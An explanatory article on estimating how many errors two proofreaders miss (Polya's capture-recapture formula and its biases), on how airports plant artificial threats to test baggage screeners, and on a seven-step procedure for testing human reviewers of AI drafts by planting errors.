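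Write *a* and *b* for the numbers that the two reviewers find and *c* for the number they share. Weisstein, in *Proofreading Mistakes*, gives the general formulas:

total errors ≈ *ab* ÷ *c*

errors that neither found ≈ (*a* − *c*)(*b* − *c*) ÷ *c*

Two statisticians published the same estimate in 1949, and demographers use it to count events such as births, according to Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example*. It can't be calculated if the reviewers found no errors in common, because *c* is then zero. It is also unstable when the numbers are small. If the reviewers had found 17 errors in common instead of 20, the estimate of remaining errors would rise from two to about five.

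The method assumes that the reviewers are independent and check the same text, and that everything they list is a real error. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) gives a rigorous theorem for Polya's argument, but real reviewers may still not be independent.

The estimate is too low when the two reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If there are 100 errors and each reviewer finds 70, independent reviewers will both find 49 on average, and the formula correctly gives 100 errors in total and nine that neither found. With a correlation of 0.4 between their misses, they will both find about 57.4 on average and both miss 17.4. The formula then gives a total of about 85 errors and fewer than three that neither found, about a sixth of the true number.

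This happens because the formula equates a large overlap with thorough reviewing, but the overlap may consist of easy errors that anyone would find. *Hazards of optimal proofreading* describes the related problem of assuming that all errors are equally easy to find when some are harder. In one set of examples, this assumption understated the number of remaining errors by a factor of at least 2.5, and in a case the paper describes as plausible, by a factor of 22.

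Polya's estimate is therefore best read as a minimum when two people do the same kind of review. If they specialise, it can be too high, because a reviewer who checks only figures and one who checks only quotations will find few of the same errors, however thorough they are. Estimating each kind of error separately reduces both the underestimate and the overestimate, provided that both reviewers look for that kind.

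### How airports test their screeners

Airports have planted errors on a large scale for years. *Threat image projection* software occasionally adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe how it works in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the threat was artificial. If it was, the screener has to examine the scan again without the added image, since the bag might also contain a real weapon.

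The artificial threats typically appear in 1% to 4% of scans. They make threats less rare, which helps counter screeners' tendency to miss things they hardly ever see. They also give screeners feedback that they would otherwise almost never get.

Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Each screener needed about 100 tests before the scores were reliable enough for a rough comparison, and about 160 to 320 before they were reliable enough for decisions that could lead to compulsory retraining. An organisation that plants ten errors a year can't fairly rank its reviewers by the results.

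The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on the artificial threats also did better on these, so the software measured a relevant skill. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the artificial ones. Scores on the artificial threats rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners became more skilled or because they came to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images once the average score approaches 90%.

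In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners judged that 34% of 600 images with artificial threats had a visual fault or showed an unlikely situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) then tested 83 screeners on the same images in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. Detection was about 6.5 percentage points higher for threats that lined up badly with the other contents, but this fault affected only about one image in six, so it raised the overall score by about one point.

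At many European airports, EU regulation also requires screeners who score below the minimum to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening. An office could copy this rule, but it should also measure false alarms, for which the airport's system gave no usable rate.

### How to test a review stage

An organisation can adapt the airport method to AI drafts as follows. The numbers are examples, and the right ones depend on how much harm a missed error could do.

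1. Set the required detection rate before the test. If one draft in 100 contains a serious error and the organisation can tolerate about one in 1,000 after review, reviewers have to catch 90% of serious errors.

2. Collect errors that the AI system has really made, from past corrections and complaints, and plant similar ones in sound drafts. Include omissions and statements that only a source check would expose. Ask a colleague who knows the subject to try to tell the planted errors from real ones, and replace any that stand out. Because these examples come from errors that somebody caught, add some from a slow, thorough audit of approved drafts.

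3. Mix the test drafts into ordinary work. Tell reviewers that tests take place, but not when, and keep the usual deadlines. Plant errors rarely, perhaps in one draft in 50, because people find more errors when errors are common. Establish the right answers for some unaltered drafts too, so that someone can count false alarms.

4. Keep a list of every planted error and a clean copy of each test draft. Hold the draft after review until a second person has removed every planted error and confirmed this against the list. Keep any real corrections that the reviewer made. If a draft is too urgent to hold, as a doctor's instructions might be, run the test on a copy that can't reach anyone who might act on it.

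5. Report serious and minor errors separately. A reviewer who finds 29 serious planted errors in a row has shown a detection rate above 90% with about 95% confidence. With one miss, it takes 46. A reviewer who reads 200 drafts a week, four of them with a serious planted error, needs more than seven weeks to reach 29. A team can get there sooner by pooling its results, but the average may hide one weak reviewer.

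6. If two people review each draft, record what each finds before they confer. Count how many of the first reviewer's misses the second catches. That shows what the second reviewer adds without any assumption about independence. If it is very little, give the second reviewer a different job or spend the time elsewhere.

7. Write down in advance what happens if the detection rate is too low. A sensible rule is to stop releasing drafts on the strength of that review, recheck the important claims in those approved since the last successful test, and find the cause. If one reviewer does badly, training may help. If everyone misses the same kind of error, the organisation should change the procedure, for example by allowing more time or putting the source beside the draft. Release can resume once reviewers pass a new test with different errors. If they fail again, the organisation should stop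 using AI for that task or add a check that doesn't depend on the same reviewers.
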